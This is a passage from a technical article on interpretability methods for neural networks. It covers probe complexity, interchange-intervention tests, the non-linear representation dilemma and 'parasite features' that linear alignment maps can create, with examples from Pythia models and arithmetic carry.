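| Both layers together, minus layer 0 | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits |

Layer 2's disadvantage shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits when the probe doesn't have to recover the word from that layer. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that layer 1 does better partly because words are easier to identify there.

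The definition of usable information doesn't specify which family a researcher should choose. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and say it must be justified from outside the theory. Critics could fairly call the choice arbitrary when a researcher reports a single family without justification. Researchers still use the definition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies it to comparisons between representations, because a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information that a given learner can't use.

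### Testing by intervention

Usable information still measures what an outside predictor can extract. Researchers can instead change a variable inside the network and check whether the output changes as expected. If this test worked on its own, the decoder's complexity might no longer matter.

A common test task asks whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, that is, whether both pairs are equal or both are unequal. A natural algorithm first works out whether the left pair is equal and stores the answer as a variable. To test whether a network does the same, researchers take these steps:

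1. They run the network on a base input and a source input, and record one layer's activations for each.
2. They apply an invertible map to both sets of activations. Some of the resulting coordinates stand for the variable.
3. They replace those coordinates of the base with the source's.
4. They reverse the map and let the network finish its calculation.
5. They compare the output with the algorithm's output when its variable takes the source's value.

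For example, if the base has an unequal left pair and an equal right pair, the answer is "no". If the source has an equal left pair, the swap should change the answer to "yes". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. The most common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to maximise this accuracy while the network stays frozen. The map, like a probe, may therefore have learned the task itself.

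Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this suspicion is justified. If the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the inputs are countable, no layer merges two inputs, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the activations identify the inputs, and a swap creates combinations of coordinates that no single input produces. An unrestricted map can send each of these combinations to whatever activations yield the desired output, so it works like a lookup table, as a memorising probe does.

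The experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Those on the equality task used small MLPs and three kinds of map: single neurons, orthogonal linear maps (essentially rotations), and invertible neural networks. In trained MLPs, accuracy for the left-pair variable dropped sharply in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in every layer with neural maps, so the variable's apparent location depended on the map. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on MLPs with random weights.

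They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The variable was the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but neural maps scored 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The maps could also align the two smaller models after training, though less accurately.

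For an algorithm that copies the first object, however, accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect that their neural maps were too small for it. The maps for the language models worked on new sentences only if the names in them had appeared in training, much as a table of words and tags works only for the words it lists.

These results lead to what the paper calls the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, while one who allows any map can confirm any algorithm. It is unclear how much a linear restriction misses. When they wrote *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though they cite examples in small recurrent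 networks.

Comparing maps of different complexity helps here too. On the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed, and linear maps followed the model's own accuracy most closely. The complexity needed for a good score therefore distinguishes a trained model from a random one, although the score of the most complex map provides almost no information about the model.

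Geiger and colleagues reply that the theorem is acceptable if "implementing an algorithm" is meant only in a minimal sense. A good explanation must also predict what the network does on inputs not used to find the map. By this standard, the failure on new names counts against the neural maps, regardless of their complexity. The appropriate restrictions then depend on what the researcher wants to explain.

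### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can link two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some feature and another that changes the output. The paper calls the combination a *parasite feature*.

Their main example is a rule that English doesn't have, in which the gender of the subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose that one activation $g$ is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another, $s$, makes the verb plural when it is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so $s = -1$ for both. A linear map can use the coordinates $g$ and $g - s$, which are −1 and 0 for "man". Replacing $g$ with its value for "woman" while keeping $g - s$ at 0 raises $s$ to 1, which makes the verb plural. The map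 created this link between gender and the verb, which the network itself never used.

A rotation is safer but doesn't rule this out. A 45-degree rotation uses coordinates proportional to $g + s$ and $g - s$, and the same swap moves $s$ only to 0, the boundary. If $g$ were −2 and 2 instead, $s$ would reach 1 and the rotation would also work. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that parasite features exist for invertible linear maps when the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to their spread, and for rotations under stricter conditions.

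The theorem for linear maps also requires the network's ordinary outputs to agree with the algorithm. It guarantees the predicted output for every pair of inputs, including a sentence paired with itself, where swapping the feature changes nothing. The gender example fails this condition because "woman" normally takes a singular verb, so checking the network's ordinary behaviour would expose this parasite.

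Addition is a harder case, because an algorithm that carries a one gives the right sums. Researchers have had trouble finding the carry with rotations. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), only 1.6% of swaps on held-out problems gave the predicted answer in one version of a model, and 12.5% in another. Rotations also fail to align the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. These failures make a more flexible map tempting.

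Sutter, Yao and colleagues added an invertible linear map on only two of the rotated coordinates, and the swaps then worked well on held-out sums. But the two coordinates looked parasitic, because problems with and without a carry differed along one direction while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which suggests the map determined the effect.

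Removing the two coordinates reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.12%, plus or minus 0.13 points. The model can therefore add almost perfectly without the two coordinates. They may still play some role, because the drop is slightly larger than for random pairs and models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

A tighter complexity limit would be an awkward way to exclude such features. When a swap changes one coordinate of Llama's 4,096-entry activations, a rotation has 4,095 free parameters and an invertible linear map has 8,190. The important difference is that a rotation must read and change the same direction, while an invertible linear map can read one direction and change another.

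### What a complexity limit can establish

When a limited probe succeeds, it proves that a simple decoder exists. If a rank-10 linear probe tags 97% of new words correctly, any later part of the network that can compute such functions could also use the information. Geiger and colleagues accept linear decoding as a reasonable heuristic for what the rest of a system can easily read. A failure is weaker evidence, because training may have missed a good probe in the family. It also doesn't show that the information is missing.

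No limit on a probe can establish that the network uses the information the probe finds. Limits on maps make intervention tests more demanding by excluding lookup tables, but a parasite feature needs only two directions, so these limits may not exclude it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where a variable is represented. A researcher who claims that a network carries a one when adding therefore also needs evidence from the network itself, such as errors in its sums after the proposed directions are removed.
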